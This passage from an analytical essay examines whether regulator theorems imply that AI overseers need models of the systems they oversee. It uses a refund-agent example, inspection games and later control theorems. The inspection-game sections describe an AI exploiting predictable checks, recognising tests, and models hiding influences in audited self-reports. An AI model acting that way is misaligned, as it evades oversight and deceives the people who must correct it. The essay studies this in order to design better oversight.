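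Wentworth did not know whether the same result held for entropy. With utility, the regulator can choose the best response to each observation separately. With entropy it can't, because how much a response helps depends on how all the other cases turn out. *A Generalization* proves that the result does hold. Suppose a regulator sometimes gives one response to an observation and sometimes another. Its overall distribution of outcomes is then a mixture of the two distributions it would produce by always giving one response or always giving the other. The entropy of a mixture is never lower than the weighted average of the entropies of its parts, so at least one of the consistent policies does at least as well as the mixture, and strictly better if the two distributions differ. The proof also allows chance to affect the outcome after the regulator has responded, which the 1970 proof did not.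 *A Generalization* notes that the resulting function from observations to responses may still be trivial, since in some cases the best regulator gives the same response to every observation.

### Behaving as if one had a model

With these repairs, the first step of the argument is mathematically sound. The simplest optimal regulator behaves exactly like one that works out the probability of each state from its observations and then decides using only those probabilities. This equivalence in behavior doesn't imply that the regulator contains the probabilities anywhere. Wentworth says that Conant and Ashby's result is also only an equivalence of this kind.

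The supervisor with the better filter follows a simple rule: "block if flagged, otherwise correct". A statistician could reach the same decision for every action by using the filter's error rates to calculate the probability of harm and comparing it with 1/101. But only the statistician would be using a model in the ordinary sense.

Somebody had to choose the rule on the sticky note. The company might have calculated it from the error rates, tried several rules for a month each and kept the one that lost the least money, or been lucky. The theorem doesn't distinguish between these because, as a reply to a commenter on *A Generalization* explains, theorems of this family are about optimal behaviour, not how a regulator learns it. *A Generalization* describes Conant and Ashby's theorem, Wentworth's repaired version and the new proof as "behavioural". They constrain how a regulator's outputs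 relate to its inputs, but not its internal structure. To show that a regulator must store a model, Wentworth needed a different theorem with further conditions, including that information arrives in stages and takes resources to keep.

The argument's later steps are about what the overseer has to know, which a result about equivalent behaviour can't establish. A company would satisfy that result even if its supervisors all followed the sticky note and had no idea why the AI sent the messages they blocked.

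### Sorting situations by the response they need

The theorem's "model" reduces to a partition, which is a sorting of states into groups. Any rule that assigns a response to each state produces one, because it groups together the states that get the same response. An optimal regulator has to separate states only when no single response is best for all of them.

In the refund example, passing and correcting tie as the best response to a routine action, correcting is best for a faulty one, and blocking is best for a harmful one. Routine and faulty actions can share a group because correcting suits both, but harmful actions need their own. The overseer therefore only needs to distinguish harmful actions from the others, which is why the first two rules in the utility table both score 0.98.

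A finer partition can still be worth having. If each correction used staff time worth 0.01, correcting both routine and faulty actions would yield 0.970 per action, and correcting only the faulty ones would yield 0.979. The company could then decide whether the gain of 0.009 per action justified teaching its supervisors to recognise faulty actions.

The required partition may be small but still very hard to make. Suppose the agent is about to send a customer's bank details to an outside address, which might belong to a thief or to the customer's accountant. The supervisor needs to put the action into one of two groups, and she might have to make several phone calls to find out which. The missing facts here are about the customer, and no amount of knowledge about the AI would supply them.

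The partition also depends on what the overseer can do. Suppose the company can withdraw the agent as well as block single actions. If a harmful action was an isolated slip, blocking it is enough. If the agent is likely to cause further harm that the filter would miss, the company should withdraw it. These two situations need different responses, so the overseer has to tell them apart, and the difference lies in the AI. They would belong in the same group for an overseer who could only block single actions.

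## Where an overseer and an AI depart from the theorem's assumptions

The argument's second step treats the overseer as the regulator and the AI as the system. Whether the theorem applies to them depends first on what S stands for in AI oversight.

### What belongs in S

S could be the AI's actions, its internal state, or the AI together with its surroundings, such as the customers, their bank accounts and the company's records. The proof narrows the choice because it assumes that R and S together determine the outcome, Z = ψ(R, S).

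The AI's actions alone don't determine whether damage occurs, because the same message can go to a customer's accountant or to a thief. The refund example has mostly hidden this, because sorting actions into routine, faulty and harmful already takes the recipient into account. The AI's internal state isn't enough either. If nothing in the agent's input distinguished the accountant from the thief, two copies of the agent could run identical computations for two customers and cause damage to only one of those customers.

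Only the broadest reading of S fits the proof, and it is also closest to what Conant and Ashby wrote. They describe S as the events in "the rest of the system", meaning everything relevant outside the regulator. When a hunter shoots at a pheasant, S includes all the variables in the dynamics of the bird and the gun except those in the hunter's brain. On this reading, an overseen AI is only part of S, and perhaps a small part.

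### When the AI's internals make a difference

On the broad reading, S still includes the AI's internal state, but the supervisor's response may not have to depend on it. Suppose the internal state affects the outcome only through the agent's actions. This holds for the refund agent, because customers gain or lose money through its actions, whatever happened in the network beforehand. If the supervisor sees the action and the relevant circumstances before she responds, she knows what each response would lead to. She can then pick the best one without knowing anything about the internals, and reading the network perfectly would not improve her choice.

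Usually she sees less than that, as in the last section's filter example, and has to act on the probability of harm given her evidence. Knowledge of the internals helps her only if it would change that probability enough to change her response. Even then, she doesn't need it if she can learn the missing fact another way before she has to act. Outside evidence is therefore enough for the best possible oversight unless two internal states of the AI produce the same evidence, call for different responses, and remain indistinguishable until it is too late to respond.

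Research on causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of how a decision-maker's observations, choices and payoffs affect one another, supports this condition. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) defines an observation as worth having if access to it raises the best payoff the decision-maker can achieve. The paper's test, which needs only the graph, is whether the observation carries information about a payoff the decision can influence, given everything else the decision-maker sees and does. An optimal decision can ignore any observation that fails this test. The paper is about what an agent would want to observe, but the same mathematics applies when the overseer is the decision-maker.

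*Agent Incentives* (2021) proves a limited converse, that whenever an observation passes a test of this kind, some probabilities and payoffs make it worth having. The graph alone can therefore show that an AI's internals don't matter to the overseer, but showing that they do matter requires specific probabilities and payoffs.

With the scores from the refund example, blocking is right once the chance of harm exceeds 1/101, or about 0.99%. If an action has a 0.5% chance of harm given the evidence the supervisor can see, she should let it through after any correction, for an expected utility of 0.495 (1 − 101 × 0.005).

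Suppose she has a tool that reads the agent's internal state and sorts it into two equally common states, one with a 0.2% chance of harm and the other with 0.8%. Both are below the threshold, so she would still allow every action and the tool would be worth nothing to her. Suppose instead that one state occurs 90% of the time and has a 0.1% chance of harm, while the other occurs 10% of the time and has a 4.1% chance. The average is still 0.5%, but she would now block the actions in the second state, and her expected utility would rise to 0.809. A phone call to the customer that separated the same two groups of cases would be worth just as much, apart from the cost of the call.

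An overseer who can wait may not need to know what the AI intends. Suppose the agent changes the bank account on a customer's file on Monday and pays a refund into it on Friday. On Monday, nobody can tell from outside whether the agent is following the customer's request or preparing a theft. The supervisor doesn't need to know that day if the company can hold Friday's payment until the customer confirms the new account. But if the payment goes out within a second of the change, she needs to know immediately, and looking inside the network may be the only way to get evidence that fast.

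An overseer may not be able to tell from outside whether the sufficiency condition holds. She could rely on a track record. If one in a thousand past actions that looked like this one caused harm, she can estimate the risk at 0.1%. But that figure averages over all the internal states that look alike to her, and it stays accurate only while those states occur in the same proportions. A company that moves its agent from refunds to loan applications cannot assume that they will.

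### Overseers who arrive too late

All of this assumes that the supervisor can still do something about the action. Janssen makes this a condition for using the theorem. In a list of his own claims, he classes it as an interpretation of the theorem and marks it as essential to his argument.

The proof doesn't exclude an auditor who only reviews past actions. In the refund table, her columns would all be the same, because her report can't change damage that has already happened. Every regulator then has the same outcome entropy, so every regulator is optimal, including one who writes "satisfactory" each time without opening the file. The theorem is true of her but uninformative, so Janssen's restriction is sensible.

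Few auditors are that powerless. If a report on the first quarter leads a manager to replace the agent in April, the auditor and the manager together regulate what happens from April onwards. According to Janssen, a regulator can keep a legal requirement within bounds only if somebody makes it measurable, senses it through some channel, and connects it to a decision rule and an intervention. An audit report that nobody has to act on lacks that connection.

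An audit can also work through expectation. People fill in their tax returns more carefully if they think somebody may audit them. Although the audit doesn't change a return that has already been filed, the prospect of one changes which returns people file. In the theorem's terms, this changes p(S), which Conant and Ashby hold fixed.

### Control over results

Janssen's condition leaves open what the overseer has to affect. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they say people can have it without direct control over AI systems. By this definition, the refund company is in control if the right customers reliably get the right amounts. It could achieve this by supervising the agent or by paying refunds only to the card used for the purchase. The second method would keep refunds out of a thief's bank account whether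 the agent was careless, deceived or malicious. The company would then be regulating payments, with the agent as one source of disturbance among several, and could switch to a different agent without changing the safeguard.

The same definition also covers harm that overseers of a particular AI would miss. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, for example if AI-generated fake evidence swamps the courts. A court would then need ways to authenticate documents much more than a model of whichever AI produced them. Chin and colleagues illustrate their framework with cases like this one but don't test it. Safeguards on results also work only where people keep some control that the AI can't reach. In the refund example, a company gives up that control if it lets its agent choose the payment method.

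Another of their examples is a delivery company that sets routes and schedules, and might promise a bonus for reaching a delivery target, but lets its drivers decide how to drive. The bonus works because drivers respond to it, so the company can't plan as if they would behave the same way under any bonus scheme.

### An AI that adapts to the overseer's rule

Conant and Ashby call S the regulator's "opponent", but S never reacts to the regulator in their proof, which is a fair assumption if S is something like the weather. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, contrasts a person without an umbrella who stays home because rain is likely with a driver who speeds although the police might be patrolling. Decision theory applies to the first case, while the driver is playing a game against a rational opponent. Tsebelis calls treating the second case like the first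 "the Robinson Crusoe fallacy".

Game theorists have studied overseers whose opponents react to them since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned work on verifying treaties. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources checks whether an inspectee is following rules it would gain from breaking. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) explains that data verification becomes a game because an inspectee who wants to conceal a violation can manipulate the data.

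Put an AI agent in the inspectee's place. Suppose that each violation gains it 1 if nobody checks the action and costs it 9 if somebody does, and that it gets 0 if it complies. If the company checks each action with probability p, the agent can expect this from a violation:

$$(1-p)\cdot 1 - p\cdot 9 = 1 - 10p$$

The result is negative once p is above 10%, so random checks more frequent than that deter the agent. The general formula in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives the same threshold. When complying has a payoff of zero whether or not the agent is checked, the threshold is the gain from an unchecked violation divided by the sum of that gain and the penalty. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) uses the chance of escaping detection instead. A state that has signed an arms treaty complies if that chance is below 1/(1 + d/b), where d is the gain and b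 the penalty. With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 9, that limit is 0.9.

Now suppose that the company checks exactly every tenth action and that the agent knows this. The company is checking 10% of the actions, but the agent can break the rules nine times, behave on the tenth action and start again. To compare the rules, say that a check costs the company 2 and an unchecked violation costs it 100. If the agent knows the rule and always does what pays best, this is what happens over 100 actions:

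| The company's rule | Violations | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Never check | 100 | 10,000 |
| Check every tenth action | 90 | 9,020 |
| Check each action with probability 11% | 0 | 22 (on average) |
| Check every action | 0 | 200 |

Conant and Ashby's proof ends by replacing a regulator that randomises with one that always gives the same response to the same state. The supervisor in this game can't tell a violation from a proper action until she checks, so always giving the same response would mean checking everything or nothing. Her loss from checking everything is about nine times her loss from random checks, and her loss from checking nothing is over four hundred times as large. The replacement is harmless in the proof only because p(S) stays the same when the regulator changes. In an inspection game, the rule with the lower loss depends on the randomness that Conant and Ashby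 regarded as unnecessary complexity.

The checks need to be random only from the agent's point of view. A list of actions to check, drawn up in advance, is a fixed rule, but it would deter the agent just as well if the company kept it secret. The company can safely publish the 11% rate, though, as long as nobody can predict the individual draws.

A defender of the theorem could legitimately count "check with probability 11%" as a single response, which would make the supervisor's response a function of the state again. But the function would be constant, like that of the supervisor who blocks everything, so her response would carry no information about what the agent is doing.

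### Checks that the AI can count

A single-round inspection game can seem too simple for an overseer who deals with the same AI every day. Bianco raised this objection to Tsebelis's model in Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990), *Crime and Punishment*, and argued for a repeated game. In von Stengel's repeated game, the inspector has a limited number of checks to spread over a larger number of periods, and the inspectee can see when the inspector uses one.

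Suppose the company can check only one action in every ten, with the same gain of 1 and penalty of 9. Von Stengel's solution is to check each of the first nine actions with probability 1/19 and the last with probability 10/19. If the company announces these probabilities and sticks to them, the agent complies until the check has happened and then breaks the rules in every remaining action. On average, the agent commits about 2.4 violations (45/19) in ten actions.

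This is much better than the nine violations under a known schedule, but worse than the separate 11% draw for each action, which prevents all violations with about 1.1 checks on average instead of one. The quota causes the extra violations, because once the agent has seen the check, it knows no more will come. A company with a fixed budget for human review could easily create this problem by accident, for example if its reviewers visibly stop work at noon.

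### Keeping up the checks

These results depend on the company continuing to check even when the checks find nothing. If the agent always complies, each check wastes money in the short run, so the company is tempted to stop. Once it stops, the agent does better by breaking the rules, and the company has to start again. If neither side can commit to a strategy in advance, both randomise in equilibrium, and some violations continue.

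Von Stengel compares this with a game in which the inspector can commit to a probability in advance, using a "roulette wheel" or another verifiable device. The inspection rate at each stage is the same as before, but the inspectee now complies as long as any inspections remain, and the inspector does better. At that rate, the inspectee is indifferent between complying and violating, but it complies in the solution because the inspector could otherwise announce a slightly higher rate. So a company with a well-behaved agent would have to keep paying for checks for years without finding anything, and an executive looking for savings might well cut them first.

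Checks can also become predictable without anyone intending it. In 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost of the ticket inspectors on the city's public transport. In Avenhaus's model, the equilibrium rate of checks is the fare divided by the fine, and the fines exactly cover the cost of checking. Munich's figures roughly fitted the first prediction but not the second. Avenhaus suggests that the inspections were not purely random, because habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone. He adds that the inspectors did not take enough account of how widely passengers differ in when and how often they travel. This explanation came after the fact and does not test the model, but an AI that can recognise when somebody is testing it has the same advantage as the fare dodgers who recognised the inspectors.

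If the overseer is itself an AI, its own training can give it less and less reason to check. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models the joint training of a "solver", which answers questions, and an "auditor", which decides whether to check the answers. In equilibrium, the rate of checking is the solver's gain from misbehaving divided by the gap between its reward for good behaviour and its reward when caught. A gain of 1 and a gap of 10 give a rate of 10%, and doubling the gap lowers the rate to 5%. A harsher penalty deters the solver, but it also leaves the auditor with less to find, and a check that finds nothing lowers the auditor's reward.

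Agarwal and colleagues therefore adjusted the rewards during training. They trained a small coding model as the solver, which either wrote a program or declined to answer, and a second model as the auditor, which could write a test to expose a bug. Wrong programs fell from 62% to 29% of the solver's responses with adjusted rewards, but stayed at about 60% with fixed rewards. On a different set of coding problems, the solver again gave fewer wrong answers than the alternatives, but it declined so often that it scored below the original model on the researchers' own measure of overall value. They trained each version only once, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

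### Whether AIs adapt in practice

When Agarwal and colleagues write that an agent has an incentive to do something, they mean only that training makes the behaviour more likely. They therefore don't need to assume a scheming AI that calculates its chances of getting caught in an inspection game. If the refund company trains its agent on the supervisors' approvals, any kind of violation that they reliably miss can become more common, even if nothing in the agent resembles a plan. Training then makes p(S) depend on the supervisors' rule.

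Evidence that models adapt to a rule during use is more mixed. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked language models which parts of a question had influenced their answers. They checked some of these reports by changing one part of the question at a time and seeing whether the answer changed. When the number of checks is limited, the natural rule is to check mainly the parts that the model reports as important. But each check used only three altered versions of the question, so even an honest report lost some points to chance. A model could avoid both the checks and the lost points by reporting that nothing had mattered.

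In a simulation, an agent that always chose the report with the highest reward hid 37% of the influences under this rule. Spreading 10% of the checks evenly, regardless of what the agent reported, made it truthful about 98% of the time with the same total number of checks.

Zhang and colleagues then gave five commercial models a choice between honest and distorted reports. When the researchers listed the expected payoff of each option, the models almost always chose to hide the influences under the first rule and to report them honestly when the checks didn't depend on the report. When the researchers only described the rule, the models adapted much less. A more capable model might calculate the payoffs itself, so this weaker adaptation is little reassurance to an overseer who plans to use the same rule for years.

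Random checks require very little knowledge of the AI, but they do require some. To choose 11%, the company had to know how the agent's gain from a violation compares with its loss from being caught. If one violation were worth 1,000 to the agent and the penalty were still 9, the threshold would be 99.1%. If each check caught only half of the violations, the original threshold would double to 20%. The company also has to know that the agent's behaviour responds to something the company can do to it, such as retraining it or shutting it down. If the behaviour doesn't respond, no rate of checking will deter the agent. The checks can then only catch violations as they happen, and holding p(S) fixed is again a reasonable assumption.

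## Later theorems that do require a model

One-line rules and random checks can work with very little knowledge of the AI because the overseer makes the same kind of decision every time. Several theorems published since 1970 concern regulators with more demanding tasks, and most of them show that such a regulator needs something closer to a model in the ordinary sense. The theorems differ in what the regulator has to achieve and in what the model describes.

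### Keeping evidence for later decisions

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth repairs the 1970 result and then adds a new theorem that splits the regulator's work into two stages. The regulator first receives X, some evidence about the system's state S, and stores a summary of it, M. Later it receives Y, which can change what is at stake, and must choose its response using only M and Y.

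Suppose a supervisor on the refund desk examines a pending payment in the evening and leaves a mark on the file. In the morning, a colleague learns how much damage would cost in this case and decides whether to let the payment through. The evidence can point to a 0.1%, 0.5%, 5% or 30% chance of harm. With a completed payment still worth 1 and damage costing c instead of 100, the highest acceptable chance of harm changes from 1/101 to 1/(1 + c), so the colleague should decide as follows:

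| Cost of damage | Highest acceptable chance of harm | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | allow | allow | allow | block |
| 100 | 0.99% | allow | allow | block | block |
| 499 | 0.2% | allow | block | block | block |

If damage always cost 100, the supervisor would need only two marks, because the colleague would make the same decision at 0.1% as at 0.5%, and the same decision at 5% as at 30%. If the cost could be any of the three, she would need four marks, because any two of the percentages lead to different decisions for at least one cost.

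Wentworth's theorem generalizes this. It assumes that the regulator makes the best possible decisions, has to carry information from one stage to the next, and stores only as much as those decisions require. It also assumes that whenever two pieces of evidence lead to different probabilities for S, the best responses differ for some value of the later information Y. Under these assumptions, M is equivalent to the posterior, the probabilities of the system's states given the evidence.

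The proof has two halves. If two pieces of evidence lead to the same posterior, they pose the same problem for every Y, so storing the difference between them would waste space. If they lead to different posteriors, some Y requires different responses, so a summary that merged them would produce a wrong decision for that Y. The summary therefore has exactly one mark for each posterior. The marks don't have to be percentages. Four coloured stickers would work if the colleague knows which decisions go with each colour.

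This result is much stronger than the one from 1970, because the regulator has to hold the information somewhere. But its conditions are strict. One is that the regulator stores as little as possible, and a company that archives every message doesn't meet it. Someone could work out the posterior from the company's archive, but perhaps nobody has.

*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, an online reply, objects that a regulator only has to model whatever affects its utility. This is why some AI systems learn to act well from estimates of how good each situation is, without a model of their surroundings. A commenter who mentions "my own version" of the theorem, evidently Wentworth, endorsed this criticism of the original theorem and, to some extent, of his own. The objection is right, but under Wentworth's last condition the problems are varied enough that every detail of the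 posterior affects utility in at least one of them. Most of those details would never matter if the loss from damage were always 100.

The model here is of S, not just of the AI. An overseer comes closest to meeting the conditions when she examines an AI once and must later answer questions that nobody has asked yet. For example, a public body might test a model before its release and later have to advise hospitals, banks and schools on whether to use it. A single pass mark would not be enough to base that advice on. By contrast, a supervisor who decides on each payment as soon as she has seen the evidence doesn't need to store anything.

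### Staying exactly on target

The internal model principle comes from control theory, the engineering discipline behind autopilots and industrial regulators. Francis and Wonham developed it in the 1970s for linear systems, whose responses are proportional to what drives them. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, restates it for systems described only by sets of states and rules for moving between them. He divides the world into the plant (the machine under control), the controller, and the exosystem (the outside process that generates the signals the other two have to follow).

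A car with cruise control might need 10 extra units of throttle to hold its set speed on a long, steady hill. If the controller adds 5 units for every km/h the car falls short, the car settles at 2 km/h below the set speed, because the extra throttle would disappear if it got back to that speed. A controller that reacted ten times as strongly would reduce the shortfall to 0.2 km/h but never to zero. Engineers solve this with an integrator, which adds up past errors and holds the total. Once the total provides the 10 units, the car can run at exactly the set speed and the integrator will keep the throttle there.

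The integrator works because it can produce a constant output by itself, just as the hill produces a constant load. If the road rose and fell in a regular rhythm, the controller would need an oscillator with the same rhythm.

Wonham's theorem makes four assumptions:

1. The whole system settles into its long-run behaviour from any starting state.
2. The error eventually becomes exactly zero and stays there.
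3. Outside influences reach the controller only when there is an error.
4. Different states of the exosystem lead to different sequences of controller states.

It follows that the controller contains a faithful copy of the exosystem's dynamics. If γ gives the controller state that goes with each exosystem state x, and the two α's are the rules by which the exosystem and the controller move to their next states, then

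$$\alpha_C(\gamma(x)) = \gamma(\alpha_E(x))$$

and γ never assigns the same controller state to two exosystem states.

The idea of the proof is that a controller with zero error receives no information from outside, so its next state can depend only on its current state. The outside process keeps changing while the error stays at zero, so the controller must be changing in step with that process on its own. If two states of the outside process corresponded to the same controller state, the controller would go through the same sequence of states after both, which the fourth assumption rules out. Wonham also sketches a second result, in which feedback is a conclusion instead of an assumption. If perfect regulation survives sufficiently varied small changes to all three parts of the system, the controller must use feedback and contain a copy of the outside process.

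The controller needs a copy of the exosystem (the hills), not of the plant (the engine). Wonham compares it to the river pilot who taught the young Mark Twain to steer by the shape of the river in his head. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, also says the controller needs to copy only the exosystem, but adds that knowledge of the plant is useful for keeping the system stable. He gives the example of an on/off thermostat, which has no integrator. The room's temperature cycles around the setting without ever resting on it, which most people find good enough.

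The theorem therefore doesn't cover an overseer who can tolerate small errors or who keeps receiving fresh information. An overseer who has to stay exactly on target might come close to meeting its conditions. If the refund company wants no backlog of payments awaiting human review, but requests jump every Monday, a manager who adds reviewers only when a backlog appears will have one for a while each week. To avoid this, she has to build the weekly cycle into her rota. That cycle comes from the customers, not from the AI agent, which is the plant here, so she needs no copy of the agent.

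An online exposition from 2025 instead puts the overseen AI in the exosystem's place. It imagines a friendly AI overseeing a superintelligent one whose workings nobody understands. The friendly AI observes the superintelligence's states through a map γ that may not distinguish all of them. If the friendly AI's next state depends only on its present one, exactly one rule for moving between its states keeps it synchronized with the superintelligence. If a long enough series of observations would also distinguish any two states of the superintelligence, the friendly AI's states match them one to one, and it is a complete copy.

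The exposition also describes a robot that walks along the whole numbers, one step to the right at a time. An overseer that observes only whether the robot's position is odd or even will always predict its next observation correctly, but will never learn that the robot is moving right.

The exposition concedes that its assumptions are too strong for real oversight, since they include a deterministic superintelligence and, in effect, perfect information about it. Its first condition also assumes most of what the argument is meant to establish. An overseer whose next state depends only on its present one is predicting the superintelligence, because it takes its next step without observing it, but an overseer who keeps observing doesn't have to predict. A complete copy would also need as many states as the superintelligence, which would be a strange requirement for an overseer meant to help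 people who don't understand the original.

### Reading beliefs into a regulator

*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) shows that when a controller satisfies the internal model principle, an observer can interpret its states as beliefs about the controller's environment that change according to Bayes' rule. Virgo and colleagues then dropped nearly all of the principle's assumptions and proved a result that applies to every good regulator.

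The good set contains the combined states of regulator and environment that count as success. A regulating set is a non-empty subset of the good set that the system never leaves once inside. A good regulator is one with at least one regulating set, so it succeeds indefinitely if it starts in that set.

Suppose an AI agent runs safely for three days after a restart but causes damage if it runs for a fourth. A warning light comes on when no safe days remain. The overseer has two states, "run" and "restart". It lets the agent run until the light comes on, then spends a day restarting it and lets it run again. Four combinations make up a regulating set: "run" with three, two or one safe days left, and "restart" with none.

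An interpretation assigns each state of the regulator a set of environment states, which an observer treats as the ones the regulator believes possible. Under the natural interpretation here, an overseer in the "run" state believes one, two or three safe days remain, and an overseer in the "restart" state is certain that none do.

Virgo and colleagues accept an interpretation only if the beliefs change as a careful person's would. Such a person would take every environment state she thought possible, work out where her action would lead from each, and discard the results that didn't fit the signal she received. The beliefs assigned to the regulator's new state must include all the states that remain. In the example, a day's running turns three, two or one safe days into two, one or none. If the light stays off, "none" is ruled out, and the beliefs that go with "run" include the other two.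 The regulator is allowed to forget things the careful person would remember. Right after a restart, she would know that exactly three days remained, but the overseer's state no longer shows this.

The theorem is that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it in this way and, under that interpretation, it always believes that its goal is met. The proof is short because the two descriptions contain the same information. The observer finds the beliefs for a regulator's state by listing the environment states paired with that state in the regulating set. The system never leaves the set exactly when these beliefs update consistently.

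The theorem covers every good regulator, but only by allowing the model to be trivial. An overseer that restarts the agent every day and never lets it work always avoids damage, yet it has only one state and always "believes" that three safe days remain. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which holds a door open though its beliefs never change. They contrast it with a detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects, and whose beliefs track what she has found out. They conclude that their theorem gives designers no reason to start by building a model.

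How much the overseer must store in its own state depends partly on what it can observe. If the warning light broke, a timer could restart the agent every fourth day, but it would have to count the days. An observer would then interpret the timer as knowing exactly how many days remained.

The model in this theorem depends as much on the observer as on the regulator, because the observer chooses what counts as the environment, the goal and the regulating set. The theorem also assumes that nothing happens by chance, and Virgo and colleagues don't think the extension to chance is obvious. Every overseer who reliably succeeds in such a setting meets the theorem's premises, including some who know almost nothing, so the theorem can't be used to determine how much an overseer needs to know.

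### Competence at many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove a more substantial result in *General agents contain world models* (2025). They ask whether an AI can become generally capable without learning how the world works.

Their environment has a finite number of states, and taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability, P. The agent can see which state it is in and picks its actions to achieve a given goal, such as reaching one state and then another. A goal can also offer a choice, such as fixing a machine or else finding an engineer. A goal's depth, n, is its number of steps. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance, where δ is its failure rate.

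The theorem is that the agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ of every one of these probabilities, with an error of at most

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If an outcome has a probability of 0.5 and the agent is perfect at goals up to depth 51, the error in estimating that probability from the agent's behavior is at most 0.1. At depth 201 it is at most 0.05. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent at depth 201, the error is still at most 0.071.

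The proof extracts the probabilities by offering the agent choices. Suppose an instruction makes an AI ask for confirmation with probability 0.3, and an overseer gives the instruction nine times. The overseer can bet either that the AI will ask at most r times or that it will ask more than r times, and a perfect overseer picks whichever is more likely. When r is 2, it picks "more than two", which has a 54% chance. When r is 3, it picks "at most three", which has a 73% chance. Someone who saw only these choices could work out that the probability lies between about 0.29 and 0.39. More repetitions narrow the range.

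Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests that the conclusion doesn't require the premise in its strictest form, at least in an environment this small.

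The result does not hold for agents that care only about the immediate effect of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover anything about the probabilities from the choices of such an agent, even an optimal one. The agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. An overseer who judges each payment separately is closer to this agent than to one that pursues long plans.

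To apply the theorem to oversight, we have to treat the overseer as the agent and the AI as part of the environment. The overseer's actions might be instructions, permissions and restarts. If the overseer could steer the AI through almost any sequence of results, its choices would reveal how the AI tends to respond to each action in each situation, which is a predictive model of the AI's behaviour. A developer who wants one system to work for millions of users with different aims needs something like this, but a company with one AI that handles refunds doesn't.

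Even a very competent overseer may know little about rare events. In the refund example, 2% of actions are harmful. For an outcome with that probability, the error bound at depth 51 is 0.028 for a perfect agent, so the theorem is compatible with an estimate of zero. The bound falls to 0.01 only at depth 393. This seriously limits what the theorem can show about overseers, who often worry most about rare harms.

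Richens and colleagues also note that their theorem shows only that the choices contain the model, not that the agent consults it. The theorem covers only fully observable environments. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents and, as its title indicates, to settings where the agent sees only part of the state or chance plays a larger role.

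The theorem has another use, with the AI again as the agent. An overseer who knows less about the world than the AI could question it about many goals and recover its world model. Richens and colleagues propose this for safety work. It needs only the AI's choices, so it would work on a system whose weights are secret. But it would give the overseer a model of the world, not of the AI.

### Counting the bits

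Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, put a limit on how much a regulator can achieve with each bit. They compare a controller that acts on what it observes with a blind one, whose actions have nothing to do with the state of the system. The limit is

$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max} + I(X;C)$$

The left side is the amount by which the observing controller lowers the system's entropy. The first term on the right is the most entropy any blind controller could remove. The second is the mutual information between the system's initial state X and the control action C, which is the average number of bits the action gives about the state.

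*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2004) illustrates this with a controller that can only keep or flip a single bit. The bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the controller wants it to be 0. Keeping or flipping it blindly leaves those odds unchanged. Suppose the controller instead has a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, and flips the bit whenever the sensor reads 1. The bit then ends up as 0 nine times in ten, so its entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.469 bits. This reduction of 0.531 bits equals the information the sensor carries about the state, so the controller reaches the limit exactly.

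Touchette and Lloyd's second proof treats an observing controller as a collection of blind ones. Each action acts only on the states that could have led the controller to choose it. On average, the entropy of those states is lower than the original entropy by exactly the mutual information. No single action can remove more entropy than the best blind controller could, since those states are another possible starting point. Pooling the results of the different actions can't lower the entropy further.

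The result depends heavily on what the controller can do. A controller that could set the bit to 0 would remove the whole bit of entropy without a sensor. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, an online guide to the theorem, compares earplugs, which reduce noise without measuring it, with noise-cancelling headphones, which have to measure the sound to produce its opposite. A supervisor who can block every action has the equivalent of earplugs, so the blind term is already as large as it can be and the theorem doesn't require her to know anything.

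The blind term is the best result a blind choice can achieve from any starting distribution, not only the actual one. Suppose an agent has developed one of eight equally likely faults, which makes 3 bits of entropy. Patch A cures faults 1 to 4, patch B cures faults 5 to 8, and neither changes anything else. The company can apply only one. After a blind choice, there is an even chance that the agent works and an even chance that it still has one of four faults. This leaves 2 bits of entropy, so the blind choice removes 1 bit. If the company knows which patch cures the fault, it can remove all 3 bits.

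The theorem's baseline for the company is the 2.32 bits (log₂ 5) that patch A alone would have removed if the agent had been equally likely to work properly or to have any of faults 1 to 4. The theorem therefore requires only that the choice of patch carry at least 0.68 bits about the fault, although one bit of information seems to have given two extra bits of control. The company could get the full bit from a test request that goes wrong only with faults 1 to 4.

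Having information does not guarantee control either. The online guide describes a game in which a player sees a five-digit binary string and has to match it to reduce the entropy of the result. A player who always enters the opposite string has all five bits of information but removes no entropy. The guide therefore treats mutual information as probably necessary for a "world model" but not sufficient. The theorem also requires only a certain amount of information, and 0.68 bits is far too little to explain what is wrong with the agent.

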